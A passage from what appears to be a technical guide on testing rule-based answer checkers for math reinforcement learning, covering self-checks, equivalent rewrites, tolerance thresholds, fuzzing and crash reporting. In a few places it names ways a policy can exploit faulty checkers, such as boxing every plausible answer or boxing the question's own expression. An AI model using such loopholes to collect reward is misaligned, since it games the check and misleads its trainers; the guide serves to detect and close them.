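It offers them as examples of correct LaTeX that SymPy cannot parse. That fits the first, where the parser expected a closing square bracket, and the third, which LaTeX prints as an ordinary fraction because it ignores the empty braces. But the second is not standard LaTeX, which has no command `\iny`. Deleting "ft" from `\infty` gives exactly this string, so a normaliser probably stripped the abbreviation for feet before the parser ran. A better grammar would not have helped with that answer. The same deletion would turn `\left`, which opens a large bracket, into `\le`, the "less than or equal to" sign.

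Hugging Face considered extending SymPy's grammar but added a string comparison instead. The guidebook lists the scores of 25 models before and after the change. All of them rose, by 2.0 to 3.1 points, with an average of 2.5. This is about the gain one would expect from the self-check. A model that answers 40 per cent of questions correctly, and does equally well on the 6 per cent with unreadable gold answers, would gain about 2.4 points if it writes those answers as the dataset does. Xin's claim that 6 per cent of correct answers are lost is less precise, since the test measured gold answers and no model output.

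The repair also made the self-check less informative. Once the harness compares strings, the gold answer `[0,1)` matches itself and passes, even though the parser still cannot read it. A model that writes the equivalent `\left[0,1\right)` may still receive no reward.

The figure describes one version of one checker on one dataset. Xin plots it beside acceptance rates for rewritten gold answers, which are a harder test, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The figure also doesn't carry over to copies of the code, so a team that uses a copy has to run the test again. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *MATH*, another implementation of the benchmark, bases one of its three scoring methods on the harness's SymPy check, and in May 2026 the institute fixed how that implementation handles dollar signs.

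### Typical failures

For each common type of problem, the table gives one string, a possible checker fault, and the result the plain self-check would give with that fault.

| Type | Gold answer | Possible fault | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | `no` | The parser reads the letters as a product, so `on` has the same value | Accept |
| Several answers | `1,-2` | The parser reads an ordered pair, so `-2,1` does not match | Accept |
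| Interval | `[0,1)` | The grammar expects matching brackets | Exception |
| Unit | `10\text{ cm}` | The normaliser deletes the unit, so kilometres also match | Accept |
| Percentage | `10\%` | The parser reads 0.1, so a plain 10 does not match | Accept |
| Thousands separator | `1,234` | The parser reads the two numbers 1 and 234 | Accept |
| Unbalanced braces | `\frac{1}{2` | The box never closes, so the extractor finds no answer | Reject |

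Five of the seven faults pass because the checker makes the same mistake on both sides of the comparison. Most of them are visible in the printed form. For example, if the parser returns `1,234` as a pair, it has misread it.

A comma can separate thousands or list items, so without the question, `1,234` could be one number or two. If the dataset uses commas both ways, the most reliable fix is to store the number as `1234` and mark lists explicitly, for example with set braces. Lists also cause a problem that the template above does not test. A policy may put each root of an equation in its own box, and an extractor that keeps only the last box will then compare one root with the whole list. Items with several answers therefore need a second template with one box per answer.

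Results for units and percentages depend heavily on the settings. Xin added a unit to gold answers in 2,782 test strings. The string normaliser and math-verify with LaTeX extraction accepted all of them, but math-verify with plain-expression extraction accepted only half. In the 20 strings with a percent sign, math-verify with LaTeX extraction accepted every answer and the other two accepted none. Twenty strings are too few to estimate a precise rate, but enough to show that a dataset with many percentages needs its own check.

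Text answers deserve the most attention because Xu and colleagues found that natural language in the gold answer or the response was the most common cause of false negatives for PRIME's checker. The self-check misses some of these cases, since a name or a "yes" matches itself as a string. An empty parse is more useful for identifying gold answers that the policy can match only by writing the same words.

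Wrapping each gold answer in the template exposes unbalanced braces that comparing the gold string with itself would miss. When the template puts `\frac{1}{2` in a box, the brace meant to close the box closes the fraction instead, so an extractor that counts braces never finds the end of the box. With a surplus brace, as in `x^{2}}`, the box closes too early, and the extracted `x^{2}` no longer matches the stored string.

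### What to do with a failing item

If a whole type of answer fails even though the notation is correct, the team should repair the parser or the normaliser. One new rule may correct hundreds of failures, but it may also cause new ones, as deleting "ft" probably did. The team should therefore rerun the full self-check after each change and keep the failing strings as permanent test cases.

If the stored string is faulty, a person can rewrite the gold answer. This takes more than adding a missing brace, because `\frac{1}{2` may originally have been `\frac{1}{2}` or `\frac{1}{2x}`, and only the written solution or a fresh calculation can show which was intended. Keeping the original string next to the new one lets others check the change.

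Some answers, such as "the function is increasing", have no useful symbolic form. A team can mark the questions with such answers in the dataset and use a judge only for those, which limits how many wrong answers the judge can accept.

The remaining choice is to drop the item, which takes one line of code. Even when only a few per cent of the data fail, the loss is concentrated in the types of answer that the checker handles worst. Xu and colleagues offer some evidence of how that affects a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, separately on 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR with easily verified answers, such as plain numbers, and on 5,000 questions from Big-Math for which they had found false negatives. PRIME's checker issued the rewards in all four runs compared here.

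The test set was HardVerify-Math, a collection of 250 questions with hard-to-verify answers. A language model graded the results because a rule-based checker would have failed on those answers.

| Model | Trained on Big-Math questions | Trained on DeepScaleR questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.64% | 53.01% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.65% | 55.82% |

Both models did worse after training on easily verified questions, by 5.6 and 6.8 points, even though the checker was known to reject correct answers to the Big-Math questions. The choice of training data changed scores by less than two points on MATH500 and Olympiad Bench, two broader test sets. On AMC competition problems, training on the DeepScaleR questions led to a lower score for one model and a higher score for the other.

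The experiment is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The gaps are 14 and 17 questions, and the standard error of each difference is about 4.4 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The training sets also differ in more than the form of their answers. Xu and colleagues chose Big-Math questions that other models rarely solved but drew the DeepScaleR questions at random, and half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math. The lower scores could therefore reflect training questions that were easier or less similar to the test questions. Still, the result is in the expected direction, and it is reason enough to try the other repairs before dropping items. A team that does drop items should report how many it lost from each answer type and source.

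### Comparing the stored answer with the written solution

A wrong gold answer still matches itself, so the self-check cannot detect the error. Finding it requires a second source for the answer, such as the written solutions included in many mathematics datasets.

For the Skywork-OR1 training data, He and colleagues used math-verify to re-extract answers from the solutions and dropped problems where the extracted answer did not match the stored one. For example, they would drop a problem if the stored answer was 3 and math-verify extracted 3√2. They drew on seven parts of NuminaMath-1.5, which holds 896,000 problems in all, and on four other sources. About 105,000 problems remained after this filter and the removal of duplicates, problems with links or possible figures, and problems close to the AIME 2024 and 2025 test questions. They do not report how many problems the re-extraction step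 removed.

For programming problems, the team ran each original solution against all of the problem's test cases and kept the 13,700 problems whose solutions passed every test. Running a program tests what it does, so this check is stronger than re-extraction, which only compares two pieces of text. If the makers of a dataset copied the stored answer from the written solution, they copied any error too, and the two will still match.

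A mismatch may occur because the stored answer is wrong or because the extractor picked an intermediate expression from the solution. Running the gold self-check first narrows down the cause. If an item passes the self-check and its companion tests but fails re-extraction, the parser can at least read the stored answer, so a person can look for the error in the data or the extraction.

People who read a few hundred of the remaining questions still found bad ones, such as "Which number is greater than 0.7", which has no single answer. No test of the answer string could have found these items, because the fault was in the question. For each of them, at least one of the model's 16 attempts had matched the stored answer. He and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on similar examples or that the answers were easy to guess. They then asked two language models to rate every problem 16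 times each and kept those with at least 9 favourable votes out of 32, which removed between 1,000 and 2,000 more problems.

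## Equivalent rewrites of the gold answer

A policy may write the gold answer `\frac{1}{2}` as `\dfrac{1}{2}`, 1/2 or 0.5, and the gold self-check covers none of these forms. A tester can generate such variants automatically by applying rules that preserve the gold answer's mathematical meaning. The checker should accept every variant, so each rejection can be counted as a false negative without manual labeling.

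Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it when the correct output is hard to know in advance. Someone testing a sine function may not know sin 1.3 to ten digits, but sin 1.3 must equal sin(π − 1.3), so a difference between the two results reveals a bug. Metamorphic tests of language models usually change the question to see how the model's answer changes, but here the tester changes the answer and looks at the checker's verdict.

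Let *V*(*a*, *g*) be the verdict on answer *a* against gold answer *g*, and let *t* be a rewriting rule. The test is then:

$$V(g,g)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; V(t(g),g)=1$$

The condition on the left keeps the rewrite test separate from the self-check. A checker that cannot parse `[0,1)` will probably also reject every rewrite of it, and ten such rejections would make one fault look like ten.

### Safe and unsafe rewrites

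| Gold answer | Rewrite | Why the meaning stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\dfrac{1}{2}` | Only the printed size changes |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}.` | The full stop ends a sentence |
| `(a+5)(b+2)` | `\left(a+5\right)\left(b+2\right)` | LaTeX now chooses the height of the brackets |
| `x+1` | `1+x` | Addition is commutative |
| `\{1,2\}` | `\{2,1\}` | The elements of a set have no order |
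| `(a+5)(b+2)` | `ab+2a+5b+10` | The two expressions are equal for all *a* and *b* |

The last rewrite always equals the gold answer algebraically, but it isn't always a correct answer to the question. If the question was "Factor *ab* + 2*a* + 5*b* + 10", the rewrite is the original expression, and a checker that accepts it rewards a model for copying it. Hugging Face made math-verify reject some inequalities for the same reason. A tester who generates this rewrite for every product in a dataset will count some correct rejections as false negatives, so the rule should run only on questions that accept any equivalent form.

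Some rules are correct only for certain types of answer. Swapping the elements, for example, is safe for a set but wrong for a point. A rule can also have a bug. Replacing every `(` with `\left(` and every `)` with `\right)` turns the interval `[0,1)` into `[0,1\right)`, which is not valid LaTeX because the `\right` has no matching `\left`. A rejection is guaranteed to be a false negative only if the rule is correct, so it is worth reading a few outputs of each rule before running thousands.

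### Xin's audit of four checkers

Xin's audit from September 2026 is the largest test of this kind discussed here. Xin started from 4,990 gold answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from MATH, Big-Math and GSM8K, and used 43 transformations in 14 groups to turn them into test strings. Xin then ran four checkers on the strings: math-verify 0.9.0 with LaTeX extraction, the same version with plain-expression extraction, the string normaliser from DeepSeekMath, and a cascade that tries string comparison, then numeric comparison, then SymPy.

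The audit covers 307,420 verdicts, an average of 76,855 per checker. Only 31,266 of the strings were equivalent rewrites. The others included the boxed answers and introductory phrases whose status depends on the contract, as well as deliberately wrong answers. The cascade accepts some wrong answers that are off by one.

Xin's contract is a matrix of which groups each checker should handle, and a rejection counts only if the checker should handle that group. Math-verify with plain-expression extraction, for example, is not expected to handle square roots or sets. Within their contracts, plain-expression extraction accepted 53.8 per cent of the rewrites and LaTeX extraction accepted 79.9 per cent. The other two checkers accepted more, up to 95.2 per cent.

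Xin also compared the checkers in pairs, using every rewrite on which both returned a verdict. The table gives the share of these rewrites on which each pair disagreed.

| | LaTeX extraction | String normaliser | SymPy cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-expression extraction | 49.9% | 48.0% | 53.4% |
| LaTeX extraction | | 31.4% | 22.0% |
| String normaliser | | | 0.4% |

The two math-verify configurations disagreed on half the rewrites. Every rewrite is correct, so one configuration was wrong whenever they disagreed. A paper that reports only that it used math-verify therefore omits a setting that can determine the reward.

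However, the figure does not reflect how most people run math-verify, which uses both kinds of extraction together by default. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* shows that NeMo RL extracts LaTeX from the gold answer and looks for both LaTeX and plain expressions in the model's answer. Xin tested the two methods separately, so neither row of results shows what the combination would accept.

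### What the acceptance rates compare

The four configurations' acceptance rates, which range from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent, have different denominators because each checker is exempt from different groups under the contract and the cascade did not always return a verdict. Xin incorrectly describes the range as a spread on identical inputs, and Gupta and Joshi repeat the mistake by describing it as the acceptance of the same rewrites.

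The contract for plain-expression extraction excludes five groups, which contain 8,313 rewrites in total. If those groups counted, its acceptance would fall from 53.8 to about 42 per cent. They include 4,146 rewritten fractions, of which it rejected 93.8 per cent, and 2,062 unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. The string normaliser also rejected every unreduced fraction, as well as all 634 rewritten sets, and its contract excludes both groups.

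When the aim is to find bugs, it is fair to leave out answer forms that a checker was never built to handle. A team choosing a checker for a dataset with many set-valued answers needs the figure that includes those forms, because the policy loses the reward for a correct answer whether the checker has a bug or doesn't support the form.

The SymPy cascade returned a verdict on 27,299 of the 31,266 rewrites (87.3 per cent). Even if it accepted 95.2 per cent of the rewrites it judged, only about 83 per cent of all rewrites would receive a reward in a training loop that scores a crash as 0.

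The cascade failed to judge mainly the difficult rewrites, so its acceptance rate among the remaining ones looks better than it should. LaTeX extraction and the string normaliser disagreed on about 9,800 rewrites. Where the cascade returned a verdict, it almost always agreed with the normaliser, and it disagreed with LaTeX extraction on about 6,000 rewrites. The other 3,800 or so disagreements between LaTeX extraction and the normaliser must therefore be among the 3,967 rewrites that the cascade failed to judge. So on nearly all of those 3,967, one of the other two checkers had rejected a correct answer.

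The cascade also rejected nearly all the unreduced fractions, although under the contract it should accept 12/36 when the gold answer is 1/3. The normaliser rejected all 2,062 of them, and the two checkers disagreed on little more than a hundred rewrites of any kind, so the cascade can't have accepted more unreduced fractions than that. Xin is right that two checkers with similar totals can fail for different reasons.

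Another difficulty is that 40 per cent of the gold answers are synthetic, and whoever writes the generator decides how often each form appears in them. Xin reports separate results for the answers taken from real datasets, where the acceptance rates are 57.5, 84.1, 87.8 and 88.3 per cent. The top two checkers change places there, although Xin says that the order holds.

The swap matters little, since the gap is half a point. Xin gives each rate a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, which treats the tests as independent. Rewrites of the same gold answer tend to pass or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger. It matters more that the differences between checkers narrow. When the synthetic answers are removed, LaTeX extraction trails the best checker by 4.2 points instead of 15.3, and the gap between the best and worst checkers shrinks from about 41 points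 to 31.

### Full stops, newlines and delimiters

Xin found that changes in whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 per cent of math-verify's failures within the contract when it used LaTeX extraction. Most of these failures came from a full stop or a newline at the end of the answer. Xin concludes that whitespace handling causes more failures than mathematical parsing.

This would be alarming if it were true of real completions, because models often end sentences with full stops. But LaTeX extraction works only on text inside a LaTeX environment, and the checker accepted 79.9 per cent of the strings, so the harness must have added delimiters to most of them. It therefore matters whether the full stop and the newline were inside the delimiters or after them.

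| Text given to the checker | Where it is likely to occur |
|---|---|
| `$\frac{1}{2}$.` | An ordinary sentence |
| `$\frac{1}{2}.$` | A displayed formula, or a harness that wraps the whole string |
| `$\frac{1}{2}$` followed by a newline | The end of almost any line |
| `$\frac{1}{2}` followed by a newline and `$` | A harness that wraps the whole string |

Hugging Face lists single dollar signs as an environment for single-line formulas only, so a newline between them may be enough to stop the extraction. The failure would then come from how the harness joined the pieces. If the newline followed the closing dollar sign and the checker still rejected the answer, math-verify would have a serious defect that affects nearly every user. The harness seems the more likely cause, because a library that failed on every sentence ending in a formula would be unlikely to have scored 96.35 per cent on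 MATH-500 completions in the scorer comparison described earlier. Xin released the transformations and the individual verdicts, so anyone who wants to rely on the 93.0 per cent should first check where the harness put the delimiters.

A team can settle the question for its own setup by running the four strings through its reward function. Some production code wraps whole answers. CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier* has a documented option, `enable_wrapping`, that adds LaTeX delimiters before parsing. It is off by default, so a bare `\frac{1}{2}` reaches the LaTeX extractor without delimiters. When a user turns it on, the code wraps both the solution and the reference answer, and a trailing newline may end up inside the delimiters there too if nothing strips the string first.

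Plain-expression extraction raises a similar doubt. The contract works by groups of rewrites, so adding a full stop after `\frac{1}{2}` appears to count as a punctuation test even for a configuration that is not meant to read `\frac`. The checker would then fail the punctuation test because of the fraction. Running the self-check first and leaving out every gold answer the checker rejects would remove such cases.

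### Reweighting the LaTeX result

Every gold answer can take a trailing full stop or newline, but only a few contain a square root or a set. In Xin's suite, about half of the tests for LaTeX extraction were whitespace or punctuation variants, roughly three per gold answer. The checker rejected 37.2 per cent of these variants and about 2.8 per cent of the other rewrites. The overall rejection rate of 20.1 per cent is close to the midpoint because the suite happened to contain about equal numbers of both.

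A policy does not write every variant equally often. If a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of its correct answers has form *k*, and the checker rejects a share *f<sub>k</sub>* of the answers in that form, the expected false-negative rate is

$$F=\sum_k w_k f_k$$

Suppose that only 5 per cent of a policy's correct answers end in one of the whitespace or punctuation variants. The expected rate is then 0.05 × 37.2 + 0.95 × 2.8, or about 4.5 per cent. Other shares give:

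| Share of whitespace and punctuation variants | Expected rejections | Part of the rejections they cause |
|---|---|---|
| 50.3% (Xin's suite) | 20.1% | 93% |
| 20% | 9.7% | 77% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 12% |

Both of Xin's main results for this configuration depend on the mix. At 5 per cent, most of the rejections come from changes other than whitespace and punctuation, so fixing how the checker handles full stops would leave most of them in place.

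The ranking of the checkers also depends on the mix of rewrites. The string normaliser beats LaTeX extraction in the audit largely because it handles whitespace. But it rejects all 2,696 sets and unreduced fractions, about 17 per cent of the rewrites outside the whitespace group. If whitespace variants made up 5 per cent of the rewrites and the other forms kept Xin's proportions, the normaliser would reject at least 16 per cent of all rewrites, against 4.5 per cent for LaTeX extraction. This calculation includes the groups that the normaliser is not required to handle under the contract.

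These numbers are illustrations. A real policy writes most of its answers in a form close to the stored one, so the proportions of sets and unreduced fractions would also differ, and both rates would probably be lower.

Xin acknowledges that real outputs do not contain the variants at equal rates, and does not estimate the effect on any model's score. Yet the paper also calls its result a lower bound on the false-negative rate for real outputs, because those contain further differences, such as unreduced fractions, which it describes as mathematically non-equivalent. This conclusion does not follow, since 12/36 equals 1/3 and Xin's own suite includes unreduced fractions among the certified equivalents. A suite that is half whitespace variants can also overstate the rate for a policy that rarely writes them. Gupta and Joshi list a rule-based checker with 10.4 per cent false negatives on MATH-500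 completions, about half the rate of LaTeX extraction on the rewrites. The checkers differ, so the comparison proves little, but it does not support a lower bound.

### Building a small suite

A rule-based checker usually treats a given form the same way each time, so a team does not need 43 transformations. A dozen, applied to about 50 gold answers of each type, will find most of the forms that the checker always rejects. The code below reuses the `outcome` function from the self-check.

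```python
def sized_brackets(g):
    if "\\left" in g or "[" in g or "]" in g:
        return g                      # the rule is not safe here
    return g.replace("(", r"\left(").replace(")", r"\right)")

rules = {
    "dfrac":    lambda g: g.replace(r"\frac", r"\dfrac"),
    "brackets": sized_brackets,
    "spaces":   lambda g: g.replace("+", " + "),
}

for item in sample:
    if outcome(item, item.gold) != "accept":
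        continue                      # a self-check failure
    for name, rule in rules.items():
        variant = rule(item.gold)
        if variant != item.gold:
            log(item.id, item.source, name, variant,
                outcome(item, variant))
```

The comparison on the third-to-last line skips answers that a rule doesn't change. Without it, every integer would count as a pass for the spacing rule. Even if all 50 answers pass under a rule, the true rejection rate for that form could be as high as about 6 per cent, and 50 answers from the same source are less informative than 50 unrelated ones.

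Rules that change the text around the answer need their own completion templates. One template should put a full stop after the closing dollar sign and another should put it before, with separate results for each. Applying two rules at once is also useful, because a model may well write `\dfrac{12}{36}`, which combines a different fraction command with an unreduced fraction. A checker that handles only one of these changes can pass the test for that change but fail the combined test.

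For a checker built on math-verify, the suite should also test each pair in reverse, with the rewrite as the gold answer and the original as the prediction. Swapping the two can change the verdict, and gold answers in datasets can have odd forms too.

The weights come from the policy. The team samples perhaps 1,000 completions from the model it plans to train, on the training questions and with the training prompt, and a short script sorts the final answers by form. Here is an invented result for questions whose gold answer is a fraction:

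| Form of the answer | Share of the policy's answers | Rejected in the suite |
|---|---|---|
| As stored | 85% | 0% |
| `\dfrac` | 9% | 0% |
| Terminating decimal | 4% | 25% |
| Unreduced fraction | 2% | 100% |

The weighted rate is 0.04 × 25 + 0.02 × 100, or 3 per cent. A plain average over the three rewrites would give 42 per cent. Unreduced fractions lose twice as many rewards as terminating decimals, so it is better to fix the handling of fractions first, provided the team has decided that 12/36 is an acceptable answer.

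The sample needs to include completions the checker rejected. Otherwise, a form that the checker always rejects gets a weight of zero and drops out of the estimate. Counting forms among all completions also brings in wrong answers, which may take different forms from correct ones, but the estimate is usually still accurate enough for deciding which rule to fix.

Some answers will match none of the rules, and the team should report their share as untested. If that share is 10 per cent, the false-negative rate in this example could be from 2.7 to 12.7 per cent, assuming the other shares shrink in proportion. The unmatched answers are the best source of new rules, because they contain forms that nobody thought of when writing the suite.

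## Wrong, empty and malformed completions

A checker that accepts every answer would pass the gold self-check and every test with equivalent rewrites. To catch it, a tester needs completions that should get no reward. These need no labels either, because the tester builds each one to be wrong. Xin, for example, changes the meaning of a gold answer by a fixed rule and counts every acceptance as a false positive. Other completions are very long or garbled, and mainly test whether the checker keeps working. The checker can reject these or log an error, provided it returns within its time limit and grades the next completion correctly.

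### Extraction

The gold answer is 4 unless the row gives another.

| Completion | Expected result | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| No text at all | Reject | The extractor also searches the prompt |
| Working that mentions 4 and breaks off | Reject | The extractor falls back on the last number |
| The same working, then an empty box | Reject | The extractor skips the empty box and keeps looking |
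| A box with 4, then a box with 5 | Reject | Any matching box earns the reward |
| A box with 5, then a box with 4 | Whatever the team's written rule says | The code and the rule differ |
| One box with 3, 4, 5 | Reject | The comparison looks for the gold answer inside the list |
| All the option letters, gold answer D | Reject | The extractor takes the last letter |
| The expression from the question, boxed | Reject | The checker does the calculation for the model |

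The broken-off completion must contain the gold answer somewhere in its working. Otherwise, a faulty fallback will pick up a wrong number and the test will pass despite the fault. An evaluation script in AReaL, a reinforcement-learning framework from inclusionAI (2025), turns off the last-number fallback for the model's answer but leaves it on for the reference solution. This is sensible because a written solution usually ends with its answer, unlike an unfinished attempt.

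Hugging Face's *Releases* lists changes in versions 0.7.0 and 0.8.0 to how math-verify handles multiple boxed answers. If any matching box earns the reward, a policy can exploit this by boxing every plausible answer.

A completion that copies the question is harder to handle. Suppose the question is "Compute 17 × 24" and the model boxes `17 \times 24`. The expression equals 408, so a checker that compares values accepts it. One fix is to require a single number whenever the gold answer is a single number. That rule also rejects `2^{10}` when the gold answer is 1024, so the team has to decide whether to accept such answers.

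### Parsing

| Answer in the box | Expected result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2` | Reject or logged error | The parser repairs the string into a different value |
| The gold answer inside 1,000 pairs of brackets | Anything except a hang | The parser exceeds Python's recursion limit |
| A number with 100,000 digits | Reject or logged error | Recent Python versions refuse to convert more than 4,300 digits by default |
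| `9^{9^{9}}` | Reject or logged timeout | The exact value has about 370 million digits |
| `1/0` | Reject or logged error | Division by zero stops the worker |
| `1e999` | Reject | Python reads it as infinity |
| `8`, when the gold answer is `2^{10}` | Reject | Python's `^` is not a power |

The last two rows can produce false positives. Some hand-written comparisons accept *a* for *g* if |*a* − *g*| is at most 10<sup>−4</sup> times the larger of the two numbers. If *a* is infinite, both sides are infinite and the comparison accepts *a* for any *g*. Python's `isclose` function handles infinity separately and does not have this problem.

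The mistake with 8 occurs when a grader passes the string to Python's `eval`. In Python, `^` is bitwise XOR, so `2^10` evaluates to 8 and the grader accepts 8 where the answer is 1024. `eval` also runs any code in the string, which is reason enough not to use it on text written by a policy.

### Comparison

The right verdict is reject for every row here.

| Gold answer | Wrong answer | Fault it can expose |
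|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,001 | A relative tolerance applied to integers |
| −127 | −128 | Rounding meant for small decimals |
| 5 | −5 | The normaliser drops the sign |
| 50 | 5,000 | An allowance for percentages works in both directions |
| 0.5 | (0, 1) | The gold answer only has to lie inside the interval |
| The open interval (1, 2) | [1, 2] | The comparison looks only at the endpoints |
| {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} | The comparison checks that the gold elements are present and ignores extras |

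As with rewrites, the tester's rules can be wrong. Changing the sign of 0 or ±5 leaves the answer correct, and a near miss may be acceptable if the question asks for an estimate.

### The off-by-one threshold

Xin tested off-by-one answers on all four checkers. Three of them rejected every one. The SymPy cascade, which accepts numbers within a relative tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup>, gave these results:

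| Size of the gold answer | Tests | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 20 | 0% |
| 10 to 99 | 134 | 0% |
| 100 to 999 | 560 | 0% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 367 | 0% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 131 | 100% |
| 100,000 and above | 75 | 100% |
| All | 1,287 | 16.0% |

For a gold answer of 10,000, the tolerance is 10<sup>−4</sup> × 10,000 = 1, so 10,001 just passes. An answer that is off by *d* passes when the gold answer is at least 10,000 × *d*. An error of 2 therefore passes for gold answers of 20,000 or more, and for a gold answer of one million the checker accepts 200 wrong integers. Even with a tolerance of 10<sup>−6</sup>, off-by-one answers pass once the gold answer reaches one million.

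The 16.0 per cent is the share of test answers at or above 10,000, which is 206 out of 1,287. The same checker would accept no off-by-one answers on a competition whose answers run from 0 to 999, but it might accept nearly all of them on a dataset of large counting problems, where being off by one is a common mistake. A tester who reports only the average leaves out the 10,000 threshold, which readers need to predict the error rate on another dataset.

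inclusionAI's evaluation code for AReaL uses the same tolerance as Xin's cascade. The exact threshold depends on the implementation. `isclose` scales the tolerance by the larger number, so it already accepts 10,000 for a gold answer of 9,999. A boundary test should include gold answers on both sides of the expected threshold.

One possible repair is an absolute tolerance, which accepts any answer within a fixed distance of the gold answer, roughly as CAMEL-AI's rounding to six decimal places does. Another is to require an exact match when the gold answer is an integer and keep the existing tolerance otherwise.

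| Comparison | 10,001 for 10,000 | 0 for 0.0000002 | 123,456.79 for 123,456.789 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup> | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Absolute tolerance of 10<sup>−6</sup> | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Exact for integers, otherwise relative | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The absolute tolerance removes the threshold but treats different very small numbers as equal and rejects sensible rounding of large ones. Exact integer comparison gives the better verdict in all three columns. It must work on integers or fractions, because ordinary floating-point numbers cannot represent every integer above 2<sup>53</sup> (about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup>). A checker that converts to floating point first may treat two neighbouring integers as equal.

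Exact comparison can reject a correct answer when the gold answer has been rounded. If the dataset stores an area of 4000π as 12,566, the checker rejects 12,566.37, which is more accurate. Marking such items as rounded in the dataset solves this and is safer than applying a tolerance to every integer.

### Execution

A useful load test puts one very slow completion into a batch of ordinary ones and runs the batch with the full number of workers. The slow completion should time out, and all the others should get their usual verdicts. SymPy's `simplify` is a good target because its running time is hard to predict. After a user reported a timeout problem, a SymPy contributor proposed giving `simplify` a default time limit based on signal handling. Such a limit would probably fail outside the main thread, as math-verify's timer does.

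Memory needs its own test, since a calculation can exhaust it before reaching the time limit. The operating system may then kill the worker, and a parent process with no time limit of its own will wait forever for the result. The checker should log the crash, replace the worker and return a normal verdict on the next completion.

To find threading faults, the tester grades the same 1,000 completions one at a time and then in parallel. Any difference in the verdicts is a fault. On Linux, Python versions before 3.14 create a worker process by copying the parent by default. If another thread in the parent holds a lock during the copy, the worker can wait forever for that lock to be released. The `spawn` setting avoids this by starting a fresh process.

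### Crashes counted as rejections

Suppose a tester gives a checker 1,000 wrong answers. The checker crashes on 900, rejects 98 and accepts 2. If the report counts the crashes as rejections, the false-positive rate is 0.2 per cent. Among the 100 answers that received a verdict, it is 2 per cent. If somebody later repairs the parser, the other 900 answers will reach the comparison, and nobody knows how many of them the checker will accept.

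In Xin's audit, the SymPy cascade returned no verdict on any of the 634 rewritten sets or the 2,062 unreduced fractions. Its failure on 12/36 was therefore a parse exception, and it accepted every rewrite on which it did return a verdict. If Xin had given it wrong sets, it would presumably have crashed on those too, and a carelessly made table would have listed 0 per cent false positives for sets. Xin reports such cells as not available.

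STACK, a system for marking mathematics exercises online, makes the same distinction in production. In its published test cases for numerical answers, a teacher's answer that is empty or contains a division by zero produces a separate result, −1, and a message asking the student to alert the teacher. The student does not lose marks for an unusable reference. The inclusionAI script and the function proposed for verl instead give a 0 when they cannot extract the reference.

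Since version 0.8.0, Hugging Face's math-verify has logged internal errors only at debug level unless the caller turns on `raise_on_error`, so a test harness that counts crashes by catching exceptions may find none. Xin used version 0.9.0 and reports that both math-verify configurations gave a verdict on every input, but doesn't mention this option, so some of the rejections it returned may have been internal errors. The tests should run with the option on, even if it is off in production.

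Gupta and Joshi recommend that papers report coverage along with false-positive and false-negative rates. For wrong answers in particular, papers should report the number of crashes alongside the number of acceptances.

### Fuzzing

A catalogue contains only the failures its writer thought of. Fuzzing generates damaged inputs automatically and checks whether the program still obeys a few basic rules.

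The tester starts with seed strings, perhaps 50 gold answers of each type that pass the self-check, together with any strings that have caused trouble before. Mutation rules then damage the seeds:

```python
def mutate(s, rng):
    i, j = sorted(rng.choices(range(len(s) + 1), k=2))
    return rng.choice([
        s[:i],                                     # cut off the end
        s[:i] + s[j:],                             # delete a piece
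        s[:j] + s[i:j] * 100 + s[j:],              # repeat a piece
        s[:i] + rng.choice("{}()[]$^_,") + s[i:],  # insert a symbol
    ])

rng = random.Random(0)
for item in seeds:
    for _ in range(200):
        damaged = mutate(item.gold, rng)
        first = outcome(item, damaged)
        if first not in ("accept", "reject"):
            save("no verdict", item, damaged)
        if first != outcome(item, damaged):
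            save("unstable", item, damaged)
        if first == "accept" and damaged != item.gold:
            save("read by hand", item, damaged)
        if outcome(item, item.gold) != "accept":
            save("affects the next answer", item, damaged)
```

The code reuses the `outcome` function from the self-check. It must run in a separate process that the tester can kill, because Python's own timers can't interrupt some hangs.

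The four conditions should hold for any input: the checker returns a verdict, returns the same verdict when run again, does not accept damaged answers, and still accepts a correct answer afterwards. Random damage sometimes leaves an answer correct, for example when it deletes a space, so a person has to review the accepted answers. Rules that always change the meaning, such as adding 1 to an integer, belong in the same loop but need no review, because any acceptance is a failure.

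A raw failure is often long and has several possible causes, so the next step is to shrink it. The tester deletes part of the string, or makes a number smaller, and keeps the change if the failure remains. Suppose the rule that subtracts 1 finds a grader accepting −3,128 for −3,127:

| Gold answer | Answer | Verdict | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3,127 | −3,128 | Accept | There is a fault |
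| 3,127 | 3,128 | Reject | The minus sign matters |
| −31 | −32 | Reject | Two digits are too few |
| −312 | −313 | Accept | Three digits are enough |
| −100 | −101 | Accept | This is the smallest failing pair |

The pattern suggests rounding to two significant figures, for negative numbers only. At least one published grader does this because it rounds every number below 1, including all negative numbers, presumably so that 0.0287 can match 0.028672. The original pair would have been much harder to diagnose inside a long completion. Hypothesis, a Python testing library, can do this kind of shrinking automatically.

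Finally, the tester stores the small case as a regression test, with the gold answer, the full completion, the expected result, the library versions and a sentence explaining the cause. The tester should also store a correct answer of the same form. If someone fixes the rounding fault by rejecting all negative numbers, the test with −101 and −100 will still pass, and only a test with a correct −100 will reveal the new error.

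### The shuffled-gold test

Gold answers from other questions make good wrong answers because they look like real ones. The shuffled-gold test pairs each question with another question's gold answer, which the checker should reject. Shuffling within one answer type makes the test harder, since any checker can distinguish an interval from an integer. The simplest method is to list the questions of each type in random order and pair each one with the next question's answer.

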